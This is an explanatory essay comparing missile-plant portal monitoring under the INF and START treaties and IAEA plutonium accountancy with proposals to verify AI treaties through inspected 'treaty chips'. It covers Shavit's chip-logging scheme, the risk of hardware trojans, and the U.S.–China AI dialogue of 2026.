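# Counting items at a plant exit and certifying the integrity of treaty chips

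## Two questions an inspector can ask at a factory

Verification in arms control means checking that the parties to an agreement keep to it. States have done this with satellites, sensor networks that detect nuclear tests, and short inspections of each other's bases. In a few cases they have gone further and accepted resident inspectors, who come from another state or an international body and work permanently at a plant. American and Soviet resident inspectors continuously watched the exits of each other's missile factories, a practice known as portal monitoring. Inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civil nuclear material stays out of weapons, work year-round at some large nuclear plants. In both settings the inspectors mostly try to establish a quantity, such as the number of missiles or the kilograms of nuclear material.

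Researchers who study how governments might verify an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) have gone back to this record because AI also depends on factories. Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few plants can make. How well the older practice suits chips depends on what an inspector would need to find out about them.

### Why an agreement on AI might rely on chips

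States may be unwilling to limit their AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, since restraint by only one side could leave it at a strategic disadvantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) start from this premise in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written largely at the research organisation RAND. One rule they consider would require developers to test each new frontier model for how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model at scale. A government that accepted such a rule would want to know that its rival was also running the tests, and running them on the model it meant to release.

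Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in the code and the data. A satellite can find the data centre but can't show what work is going on inside it. The chips handle every step of that work, so Shavit proposes to have them keep a record.

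His scheme has two parties: a Prover, which develops the AI system and wants to show that it is following the rules, and a Verifier, which wants to check. Shavit considers both a government overseeing its own companies and one state overseeing another, but only the second case matters here. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs beneath everything else, occasionally saves a copy of the neural network weights in the chip's memory. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, so a saved copy works as a fingerprint of the training under way at that moment. The Prover keeps a transcript of each training run, with its data, its settings and some intermediate versions of the model. When the Verifier inspects a random sample of chips, the Prover has to match each saved fingerprint to a transcript, and the two parties check that retraining from the transcript would have produced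 it. They work with hashes, short codes computed from the files, so that the Verifier need not see the model. Finally, the countries that produce the chips monitor the supply chain, because a Prover with a secret stock of extra chips could train on those and present compliant records for the rest.

States that distrust each other rely on a treaty chip to work correctly so that they can verify an agreement. It need not be a chip that trains AI. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of verifying, only one of which uses features built into the AI chips. Two others use separate taps on the network cables between AI chips and sensors that measure such things as power consumption. They also use small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure and use to analyse the results. The remaining three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The processors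 in the taps and the secured clusters would also be treaty chips, so there might be an enormous number of treaty chips to look after or comparatively few, depending on the scheme.

### Why the maker is a suspect

Many people work on a chip before it reaches a customer. Engineers describe the circuit in a hardware description language, which is roughly a programming language for logic. Software turns the description into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, a geometric plan of the transistors and wires in each layer. A mask shop writes the pattern of each layer onto a mask, a plate that acts as a stencil for light. The foundry, a factory that often makes chips to other companies' designs, projects the masks in turn onto a silicon disc called a wafer, etching or depositing material after each exposure. After some months the wafer carries dozens or hundreds of identical chips. Technicians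 test the chips and saw the wafer apart, and a packaging plant mounts each good chip on a base, often alongside memory if it is an AI chip, and seals it. The customer receives a sealed, labeled part, which in a modern AI chip contains tens of billions of transistors.

Several companies in several countries may share this work, and any of them could insert a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to a chip's design or manufacture that makes it misbehave under chosen conditions. In a treaty chip, it might be a small group of extra gates that stay idle until a particular number appears in memory, then suppress the next saved fingerprint. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it, since nobody would think to try that number.

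The most rewarding target would be the root of trust, the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys and checks its software. The chip's other security claims depend on it. In Shavit's scheme, the Verifier trusts the saved records because hardware on the chip attests to the firmware that made them. Typically the root of trust does this by signing a statement with a key that exists nowhere else. A Prover with a copy of the key could sign false statements, and the Verifier would accept forged records.

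That is why the state that designs or makes a treaty chip cannot simply supply it and expect others to trust it. Shavit models the Prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. He requires the system to withstand sophisticated hardware, software and supply-chain attacks by government hacking groups. A Prover that also controls the chip's design or the factory has an unusually good chance of breaking the rules while appearing compliant.

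Having the Verifier's side make the chips instead does not help much, because the Prover would have to install a rival's hardware next to its most valuable models, where a trojan could leak them or shut the data centre down. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the worry that verification would let in spies and saboteurs first in its list of obstacles. The later paper led by Baker describes untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge for features built into AI chips. One remedy it proposes is to use openly published and heavily vetted designs, then scan the finished hardware and compare it with the published description, but it lists that comparison as an open research problem.

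### Counting and certifying

Suppose a town buys its padlocks from a factory it does not trust. A guard at the factory gate can count the padlocks as they leave and, with a little care, tell the large model from the small. The town may also want to know whether each padlock opens to a master key that the manufacturer has kept. Counting cannot answer that, and neither can trying the key sold with the lock, because another key might work too. A locksmith could saw one lock apart to check, but that would destroy the lock and leave the others unchecked.

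An inspector at a chip plant can ask the same two questions: how many chips left the plant, and is each one what it should be? The second question is about integrity. A chip has integrity if it has the agreed circuits, has nothing added, and has not been altered since it was made. A chip that does everything the specification requires still fails if it has anything added.

An agreement on AI would need answers to both questions. Baker and colleagues split verification into checking that a state's declared uses of computing power comply with the agreement, and checking that it has no undeclared uses. Counting chips mostly helps with the second. If a plant made 100,000 chips and the declared data centres hold 90,000, somebody has to account for the other 10,000. Certifying the chips' integrity mostly helps with the first, because even if every chip is counted, the Verifier can trust a record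 of declared work only as far as it can trust the chip that produced it.

Baker (2023) already considers separately how inspectors might detect efforts to get advanced AI chips to undeclared locations, efforts to host them there, and efforts to tamper with the design features of chips at known locations. The first two concern the number and location of chips, and the third concerns their integrity. Baker writes that verifying the "presence and integrity" of mechanisms on chips would presumably require inspections.

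### The argument under examination

The case for doubting the plant precedents runs through four premises, the last of which follows from the others.

1. Inspection arrangements at missile and nuclear plants verify numbers and kinds: how many items, or how much material, of which declared type.
2. Treaty chips need assurance about each unit's internal logic.
3. An inspector cannot judge that logic at a plant's exit.
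4. So the plant precedents transfer to treaty chips only in part.

Baker's summary of the nuclear record gives premise 1 a good deal of support. Inspections under US treaties with the Soviet Union and later Russia mostly involved simple measurement, and the IAEA's work at declared facilities centres on checking the accounts of nuclear material. But he also lists verifying the layout of facilities among the IAEA's tasks there, which means checking whether something has been built as declared. That is closer to the integrity question than a count is, so it is somewhat unclear how much "numbers and kinds" leaves out.

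The important word in premise 2 is "each". Shavit's inspectors check only a random sample of the Prover's chips. This is reasonable for his purpose, because a large training run uses many chips at once and leaves traces on all of them. But someone who hides a circuit may put it in ten chips or in every one, and Shavit's sample was not designed to account for that choice.

Premise 3 looks secure as long as the inspector stays at the exit, because a sealed package would look and weigh the same with or without a trojan inside. But a host state might allow inspectors further in, and some proposals for chip plants would have them watch the manufacturing itself. It is harder to say whether they would learn enough there.

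Baker is optimistic that inspections of integrity could adapt methods that states accepted in the nuclear case, with three or more layers of defence. He thinks that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties would fall to levels that nuclear arms control managed. One of those preparations, however, is to develop private, secure and affordable methods for verifying that hardware complies once inspectors have access to it. A sceptic can fairly reply that whether such methods can be developed is what is in dispute, and that resident inspectors at missile plants never had to invent them.

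Baker and colleagues, writing two years later, offer some support to both camps. They outline a plausible answer to every implementation challenge they identified, but they expect that determined states could circumvent the chip-based and device-based methods until research makes substantial progress. Both studies rely on documents and analysis, with 18 expert interviews in the later one, and neither tested hardware.

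### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No treaty in force relies on chips to verify limits on AI, and none appears close. The United States and China have begun a loosely defined dialogue on AI. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* that officials from the two countries held a first session in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month. Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, announced in *Urgent* that the two governments would establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Kelly, Mishra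 and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Expectations for November were modest. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

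Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The most concrete result came a day later, when Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chip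 inspections would be a poor way to check it in any case, since a command post can follow or break a rule about who gives an order with the same hardware.

Meanwhile, the trade in chips has become more contentious. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. If China succeeds, each government could be asked to trust chips that its rival designed and made.

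What followed September is hard to trace. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reported that the two governments had set their next session for 27 November. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, still described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It also quoted Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposing that the two sides first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

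## What missile portal monitoring verified

The first premise of the argument, that inspectors at missile plants verify the numbers and kinds of items, rests largely on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

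Inspectors could confirm that a missile had been destroyed, but a factory could build another, so each side gained the right to keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one of the other's plants for up to 13 years. The American inspectors went to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, near the Ural Mountains, which had assembled the Soviet SS-20 missile. The Soviet inspectors went to Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had produced rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

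### One gate for everything large

The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* reproduces the treaty and its protocol on inspections. The host had to keep an agreed perimeter around the plant and send every vehicle that could hold a banned missile through a single portal, with at most one road and one rail line, no more than 50 metres apart. The host could keep two other exits, where the inspecting side could install sensors. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter and put up a few small buildings just outside it, along with scales, cameras and equipment for measuring vehicles.

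Whatever came to the portal then went through a sorting procedure:

1. Before a shipment large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile reached the portal, the plant had to declare it and state whether it contained a missile or missile stage of that size.
2. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. One that was too small or too light to hold a banned missile went on its way.
3. If a vehicle was big enough but the plant had declared no missile, the inspectors could look inside it. If they found a container that could hide one, the plant had to show that it did not.
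4. If the plant had declared a missile, the inspectors could weigh and measure its canister and take an image of the contents. Eight times per calendar year, they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile.

The size threshold determined which vehicles the inspectors would ignore. At Votkinsk the threshold was the size of an SS-20 launch canister, which was 19.32 metres long and 2.14 metres across. An SS-20 without its canister would have been smaller than that. To close this gap, the Soviet side promised in an agreed minute of May 1988 that nothing would leave the plant with dimensions between those of the bare missile, less its front section, and those of the canister. In return, the Americans agreed not to inspect anything smaller than the canister.

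The size threshold at Magna was much lower, because the inspectors were looking for a single stage of a smaller missile. The US On-Site Inspection Agency ran the American inspections and escorted the Soviet ones. According to a history of the agency hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet inspectors checked whether a missile stage or other cargo was more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The two sides cut the length to 3.25 metres in December 1989.

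Inspectors began work at both plants in early July 1988 with very little equipment. Soviet inspectors at Magna watched 400 to 500 vehicles enter and leave each week, walked a two-mile fence, and measured large cargo with a tape and a fixed rod. At Votkinsk, according to FAS, a duty officer and three inspectors per shift watched the portal around the clock, while others patrolled a perimeter of 4.7 kilometres. The Americans always worked in pairs, and the team's nurse also took 12-hour turns watching the traffic. By June 1989 they also had closed-circuit television, traffic gates, and infrared devices that measured the profile of passing trucks and railcars.

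Inspectors and escorts both signed the measurements. Within three days of the end of each month, the inspection team leader had to give the escorts a written report, in English and Russian, listing any measurements taken and the number of vehicles that had left carrying declared missiles. The host could add comments, and each side kept a copy. Over the years, these documents gave the two governments a shared record of what had come out of the plant that neither could easily disown.

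### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

At Magna, the inspectors only had to make sure that a discontinued product didn't reappear. Votkinsk was harder because the plant went on assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the INF Treaty did not cover. Like the banned SS-20, the SS-25 was carried on and launched from a truck. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) called it essentially a variation of the SS-20.

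The treaty allowed each side to produce one type of missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile, provided that no other stage was similar. The banned SS-20 had two stages and the permitted SS-25 had three. Their first stages looked alike, so an inspector had to examine the second stage to tell the missiles apart. But the second stage was inside a sealed canister in a railcar, and an SS-25 canister was large enough to hold an SS-20. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, American inspectors had to be sure that the Soviets weren't sneaking SS-20s out in SS-25 canisters.

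Until a better method was ready, the inspectors relied on external measurements and the eight openings a year. During an opening, the plant removed the front end of the canister, and the inspectors measured the length and diameter of the stages without taking the missile out. These openings would probably have missed a single SS-20, but they would have had a fairly good chance of catching a sustained programme. Suppose that fifty canisters left in a year and one of them held an SS-20. Eight openings chosen at random would find it 16 percent of the time. If five held SS-20s, the inspectors would find at least one about 60 percent of the time, and if the plant kept that up for three years, the chance of discovery would rise above 90 percent.

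The Americans wanted to examine every missile with CargoScan, an X-ray machine in a building at the portal. A cable would pull the railcar through the building, and the machine would measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. According to FAS, the US government always regarded the system as critical. The government would not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until CargoScan was running.

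Getting the CargoScan X-ray machine ready took almost two years. In June 1989, according to FAS, Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents, finish the buildings and agree on operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum of agreement that covered CargoScan and almost every other aspect of portal monitoring. The X-ray source arrived in January 1990, and American experts tested the machine and declared it ready.

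### The dispute of March 1990

The Soviet side disagreed that the X-ray machine was ready. In late February, officials at Votkinsk raised concerns about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, how the two sides would operate the machine together, and whether the X-rays were safe. Lifflander (2015), who was one of the American inspectors at the plant, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the officials worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details an image might reveal. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that the Soviets wanted the machine to photograph only as much of the missile as it needed to establish the dimensions.

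On 1 March a railcar with a missile came through the portal. The Americans measured it in the usual way and asked to scan it. The Soviets refused to move it into the scanner, and the two sides agreed to park it in a nearby inspection building while their governments talked. It stayed there under joint watch for more than a week, while the plant ran up fines for late delivery. Lifflander remembers tossing a foam football with the Soviet guards, who had put their weapons on the floor.

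On 9 March the plant announced that the railcar would leave. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, protested that the Soviets had denied the United States its right to an image, and asked them to open the canister instead. They opened it, and by Lifflander's account the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which suggested an SS-25. The railcar left without a scan. According to FAS, two more missile-carrying railcars left later that day after only a manual inspection.

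US Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days going through the procedures. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do what the memorandum allowed, and by the end of March it was scanning missiles. Lifflander writes that the Americans classified the affair as an "ambiguity", not a violation.

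These accounts come almost entirely from the American side, so they may understate how reasonable the Soviet objections were. An X-ray image that shows the edge of a rocket stage may also show how the stage was built. The Soviets had already let foreigners live at the gate of a secret factory, measure its products and look inside some of them, but they resisted a machine that could record more of a missile's interior than the treaty required. They accepted it for every missile once they were satisfied that its use was limited to the one measurement the Americans needed.

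Two hostile states agreed on a way to look inside a sealed product without opening it, even though it was one of the most sensitive products either of them made. This offers some encouragement for adapting plant inspections to chips, but the machine's task was easy because it only had to measure the length and width of one large object.

### From resident inspectors to serial numbers

The INF Treaty allowed both countries to conduct on-site inspections until 31 May 2001. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk longer under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. They signed it in July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994. START I provided for continuous monitoring of plants that assembled intercontinental missiles, such as the SS-25, for mobile launchers. Besides Votkinsk, the monitoring covered plants at Pavlohrad in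 Ukraine and Promontory, Utah.

Portal monitoring under START I used much the same method as under the INF Treaty, but its purpose had changed. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment that the inspecting side could install at the portal, beginning with television cameras. The INF Treaty had banned SS-20s without limiting SS-25s. START I did limit the SS-25, so inspectors now had to count the missiles as well as identify them. FAS's *Annex 1*, one of the inspection annexes, gave them the right to confirm the numbers of items and, where applicable, their "types, variants or versions".

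START I also introduced a way to tell missiles of the same type apart. Each missile for a mobile launcher carried a unique serial number, which the country that owned the missile applied. Monitors at the portal could read the number on the canister as the missile left the plant, and other inspectors could later read it at a base or storage site and match it to the records. A missile whose number was missing from those records would have raised an immediate question about where it came from.

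START I expired in December 2009, and the resident inspectors went home. Its successor, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011 and did not provide for continuous monitoring of plants. Instead, each side had to give the other at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left a production plant. Every long-range missile, including those on submarines, carried a unique identifier, and each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at the other's declared bases and facilities.

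Inspecting declared sites was cheaper and less intrusive than monitoring the plant gate, but it gave the inspecting side less direct evidence. A guard at the gate sees every missile that leaves through it, while a visiting inspector sees a few missiles at declared sites and compares their numbers with records the host supplied. A host that secretly built a missile could leave it out of the records and keep it away from those sites. The inspecting side then depends on its satellites and on the host's fear that an unlisted missile will be discovered.

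The United States and Russia halted New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension its terms allowed.

### What a clean record supported

If the monthly reports from Votkinsk contained no anomaly for a year after CargoScan began work, the Americans could conclude with good confidence that no complete SS-20 in its canister had left through the portal that year. They could conclude roughly the same about the rest of the perimeter, because inspectors patrolled it and a missile of that size is hard to move over a fence. They could be less sure about the period before March 1990, because they had looked into only a few canisters.

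It is hard to say how well the system would have caught a determined cheat. None of the accounts of Votkinsk describes an inspector finding an SS-20 at the portal, which is what one would expect whether monitoring deterred the Soviets from cheating or they never wanted to. They destroyed their last declared SS-20 in May 1991.

The inspectors learned very little about the SS-25s they let through. They measured length, diameter and weight, and the protocol required them to leave each missile undamaged and in its canister. They could not check its guidance system, for example, or whether its motors would have fired. They also could not check everything the treaty specified about its stages. The treaty allowed a stage that resembled one from an SS-20 only if the two were not interchangeable, but the inspectors at the portal had to confirm only how many stages looked similar.

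For the most part, inspectors needed to know only which type of missile was in a canister, because the treaty's rules applied to types. Each existing type had an agreed maximum number of warheads, and every missile of that type counted as carrying that number, whatever was actually on board. If a country had flight-tested one missile of a type as a weapon, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. The range of a new ballistic missile was defined as the longest distance at which its owner had tested it, and the other side could watch tests from afar.

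Portal monitoring also covered only one plant, so it could not detect banned missiles that a state made or kept elsewhere. In the same month as the CargoScan dispute, Washington learned that East Germany secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty banned. Moscow replied that it had transferred them before the treaty took effect and did not have to destroy missiles that it no longer owned. The record at Votkinsk could not have helped to settle the matter.

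Even at the plant itself, the treaty's coverage had gaps. The INF Treaty also banned ground-launched cruise missiles, which are much smaller than an SS-20. The SSC-X-4, a cruise missile that the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed, had a launch canister 8.39 metres long and 0.65 metres across. A truck carrying this missile in its canister could have left Votkinsk without an inspection, because the Americans had agreed to ignore anything smaller than an SS-20 canister. So could a truck carrying a single SS-20 stage to another plant for assembly.

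### The missile that came from elsewhere

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was over a cruise missile. *INF Treaty*, a chronology by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates an early American accusation to a classified Senate meeting in November 2012. In July 2014 the State Department publicly declared that Russia had violated the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, though its report did not identify the missile or give dates. The department repeated the finding every year until 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The missile became known as the 9M729, and American officials linked it to Novator, a design bureau in Yekaterinburg.

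Russia denied violating the treaty. After reports in February 2017 that it had deployed the missile, The Moscow Times (2017) quoted the head of a parliamentary committee who called the allegations part of an information war. The Kremlin's spokesman said nobody had formally notified Russia of a compliance problem, although the State Department had published its first finding more than two years earlier. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including its installation of missile launchers in Romania. The United States withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019.

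The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, and the last Americans left Votkinsk in 2009, before they could have had any reason to look for the 9M729 there, so portal monitoring did not fail in this case. Inspectors at full strength would probably have missed the missile too, because it was too small for the threshold and came from a different organisation in a different city. If anything, that is more damaging than a failure would have been, since a state that knows which exits are monitored can use others.

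The dispute also shows that the two governments lost a source of shared evidence when the inspectors left. At Votkinsk in 1990, both sides had looked at the same missile, so they largely agreed on the facts even while arguing about the scanner. With the 9M729, the Americans relied on their own intelligence and published little of it, so the Russians could deny the charge without explaining any shared evidence. Some commentators proposed a one-time inspection of the missile. But the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, which an inspector could not have determined from the outside of the missile.

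### Was it mere counting?

Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at Votkinsk had to establish that no canister leaving the plant held a banned missile. They relied on an X-ray machine, a limited right to look inside canisters, and rules that placed much of the burden of proof on the plant. The treaty set no limit on how many SS-25s could leave, so the number of canisters in the monthly report didn't by itself prove compliance. Counting became central only with START I, and by then the inspectors were also tracking individual missiles by serial number.

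"Numbers and kinds" is still a fair description, and premise 1 requires nothing more. Every test at the portal relied on size, weight or the number of stages. Those were enough because a missile with the second stage of an SS-25 is not an SS-20. An inspector at the exit has no similar measurement for detecting a hidden circuit in a chip. An AI agreement could borrow the negotiators' other method and count every chip of a declared model as having that model's computing power. But it could not assume that every chip matches its declared model, because the concern is that some do not.

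## What nuclear material accountancy verifies

A guard at a gate can count missiles because each one is a separate object several metres long. A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid to recover plutonium, which flows through pipes as a liquid and later fills cans as a powder. Someone could collect enough for a bomb by taking a little from many places. IAEA inspectors therefore have to measure the plutonium as well as count items. Their main method at such plants is material accountancy, an audit of the plutonium in kilograms.

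### Closing the balance

The plant's operator records all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. Usually once a year, the operator also clears out the equipment and measures what is on hand. The two sets of figures give the material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between what the books say should be present and what the operator measured:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

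Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. According to the books, 600 kg should remain. If the operator finds only 570 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 30 kg. IAEA inspectors examine the records, measure some of the containers and take their own samples, so they may detect a false entry in the books.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) explains that the MUF should be zero wherever material stays in separate, intact items, such as the fuel assemblies of a power reactor. Any other figure there indicates a problem, perhaps just a clerical mistake. A plant that handles liquids and powders almost never has a MUF of zero, because every measurement is slightly off. Its MUF can even be negative, meaning that the plant measured more plutonium than its records show.

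The IAEA judges the size of a discrepancy against the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). These figures allow for losses during manufacture, but some critics consider them too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* contains estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American advocacy group, that 6 kg of weapon-grade plutonium would be enough for a 20-kiloton bomb with low technical skill, and 3 kg with high skill.

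The IAEA also has to find a loss quickly. It estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks. Its traditional goal for separated plutonium is therefore to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month.

### How much can disappear into the error

The usual measure of error in a balance is its standard deviation. If nothing is missing, about two-thirds of balances fall within one standard deviation of zero, and about 95 percent within two. For a plant that reprocesses plutonium, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of 1 percent of the material handled, a value it set in the 1970s based on operating experience.

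Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year at full operation, according to Rising Powers Initiative. One percent of that is 80 kg, so an honest operator could easily report a MUF of several significant quantities.

Suppose the inspectors accept a false alarm in 5 percent of the years when nothing is missing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the inspectors should raise the alarm when the MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. But if someone took exactly 132 kg, the measured MUF would fall below that threshold half the time. To give the inspectors a 95 percent chance of noticing, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.29 standard deviations. That is about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

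| Plutonium removed over the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

An annual balance at this plant would hardly distinguish the theft of one bomb's worth of plutonium from no theft. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made much the same calculation for Rokkasho and got 246 kg, which implies a slightly smaller throughput. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) reports his result. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longstanding critic of reprocessing, writes that the IAEA once adopted a looser goal based on what its measurements could achieve, and later apparently dropped it.

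Inspectors could lower the threshold, but that would cause more false alarms. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 percent as a typical false-alarm rate. Using that rate instead of the 5 percent used here would raise the detectable loss to about 318 kg.

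The problem is largely due to scale. A plant with the same 1 percent error that handled only 100 kg a year would have a standard deviation of 1 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 3.3 kg. A large plant can get some of this benefit by closing its balance more often. The plant in the example handles about 154 kg in a week, so a 1 percent error comes to 1.5 kg and inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg. Miller found that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt loss of a significant quantity.

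Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate what is in the pipes while the plant runs, but this introduces new errors. Gradual theft is also harder to detect than rapid theft. If an instrument reads slightly high every week, repeating the measurement does not cancel the error, which can conceal small thefts all year.

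### When the books did not close

At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, which mixed plutonium and uranium powders, the MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. The operator believed that powder had stuck to the equipment, and its instruments could measure such deposits to within about 15 percent. An error of 15 percent on 69 kg is more than a significant quantity, so the IAEA could not rule out a diversion from those readings alone. It asked the operator to cut open the sealed boxes in which workers handled the powder, but the operator resisted until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

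In this case accountancy revealed a real discrepancy, and the explanation was apparently innocent. But for years the IAEA could not say so with confidence, and a government that had stolen the plutonium could have given the same explanation and caused the same delays.

At the British reprocessing plant Thorp, by contrast, a real loss went unnoticed for eight months. A broken pipe leaked about 190 kg of dissolved plutonium inside the plant, nearly 24 significant quantities. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning. According to Lyman, the first warning came in March 2005, when the plant's safeguards department noticed that less plutonium was reaching a measuring tank than the shipping records implied. Confirming the leak took another month, although nobody was trying to hide it.

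### Seals, cameras and constant presence

Because the balance is too coarse to detect one bomb's worth of missing material, the IAEA supplements it with other measures. Inspectors can measure a container once, seal it and later check only the seal. As Baker explains, if the seals and cameras indicate that nobody touched the material, the earlier measurement still holds. Stored material then adds little new error to the next balance.

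Kuperman and colleagues describe seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and cameras over the used fuel pools and the route to the machines that chop up the fuel. They consider these a useful complement to better accounting but not a substitute for it, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks to monitor them all.

Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, call the safeguards at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant the most challenging the IAEA had faced. Discussions began in 1988, long before the plant could operate, and an international forum spent four years on how to inspect plants of that size. A diagram by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2006) includes cameras on the arriving fuel, systems that monitor the solutions, instruments that measure plutonium in canisters, and an on-site laboratory. To save effort, the planners also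 studied giving inspectors an authenticated copy of the signals from the operator's instruments, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*.

Continuous presence mainly lets inspectors follow up an odd reading the same day, watch someone draw a sample, and keep the operator from planning around their visits. It does not reduce the 80 kg standard deviation, but it makes it harder for a thief to get 8 kg out of the building. Inspectors have to combine their judgement of how hard that would be with the material balance.

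The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, and Kuperman and colleagues both accept that measurement error is a serious limit, but they disagree about how much the other evidence makes up for it. The panel thinks that techniques from civilian plants such as Rokkasho could verify a treaty banning the production of material for weapons, according to slides by JAEA (2011). Kuperman and colleagues report that in 2009 the panel even suggested replacing continuous presence at operating commercial plants with random inspections at short notice. They fear that the IAEA is relaxing its checks at plants because it is too confident of finding any secret facility where a state could process stolen material.

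The IAEA's annual conclusions rest on that broader judgement. For 2024 it concluded that the items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had "remained in peaceful activities", as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported. That conclusion concerns what the states did with the items and provides very little evidence of how well the items were made.

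### Why a theft leaves a deficit

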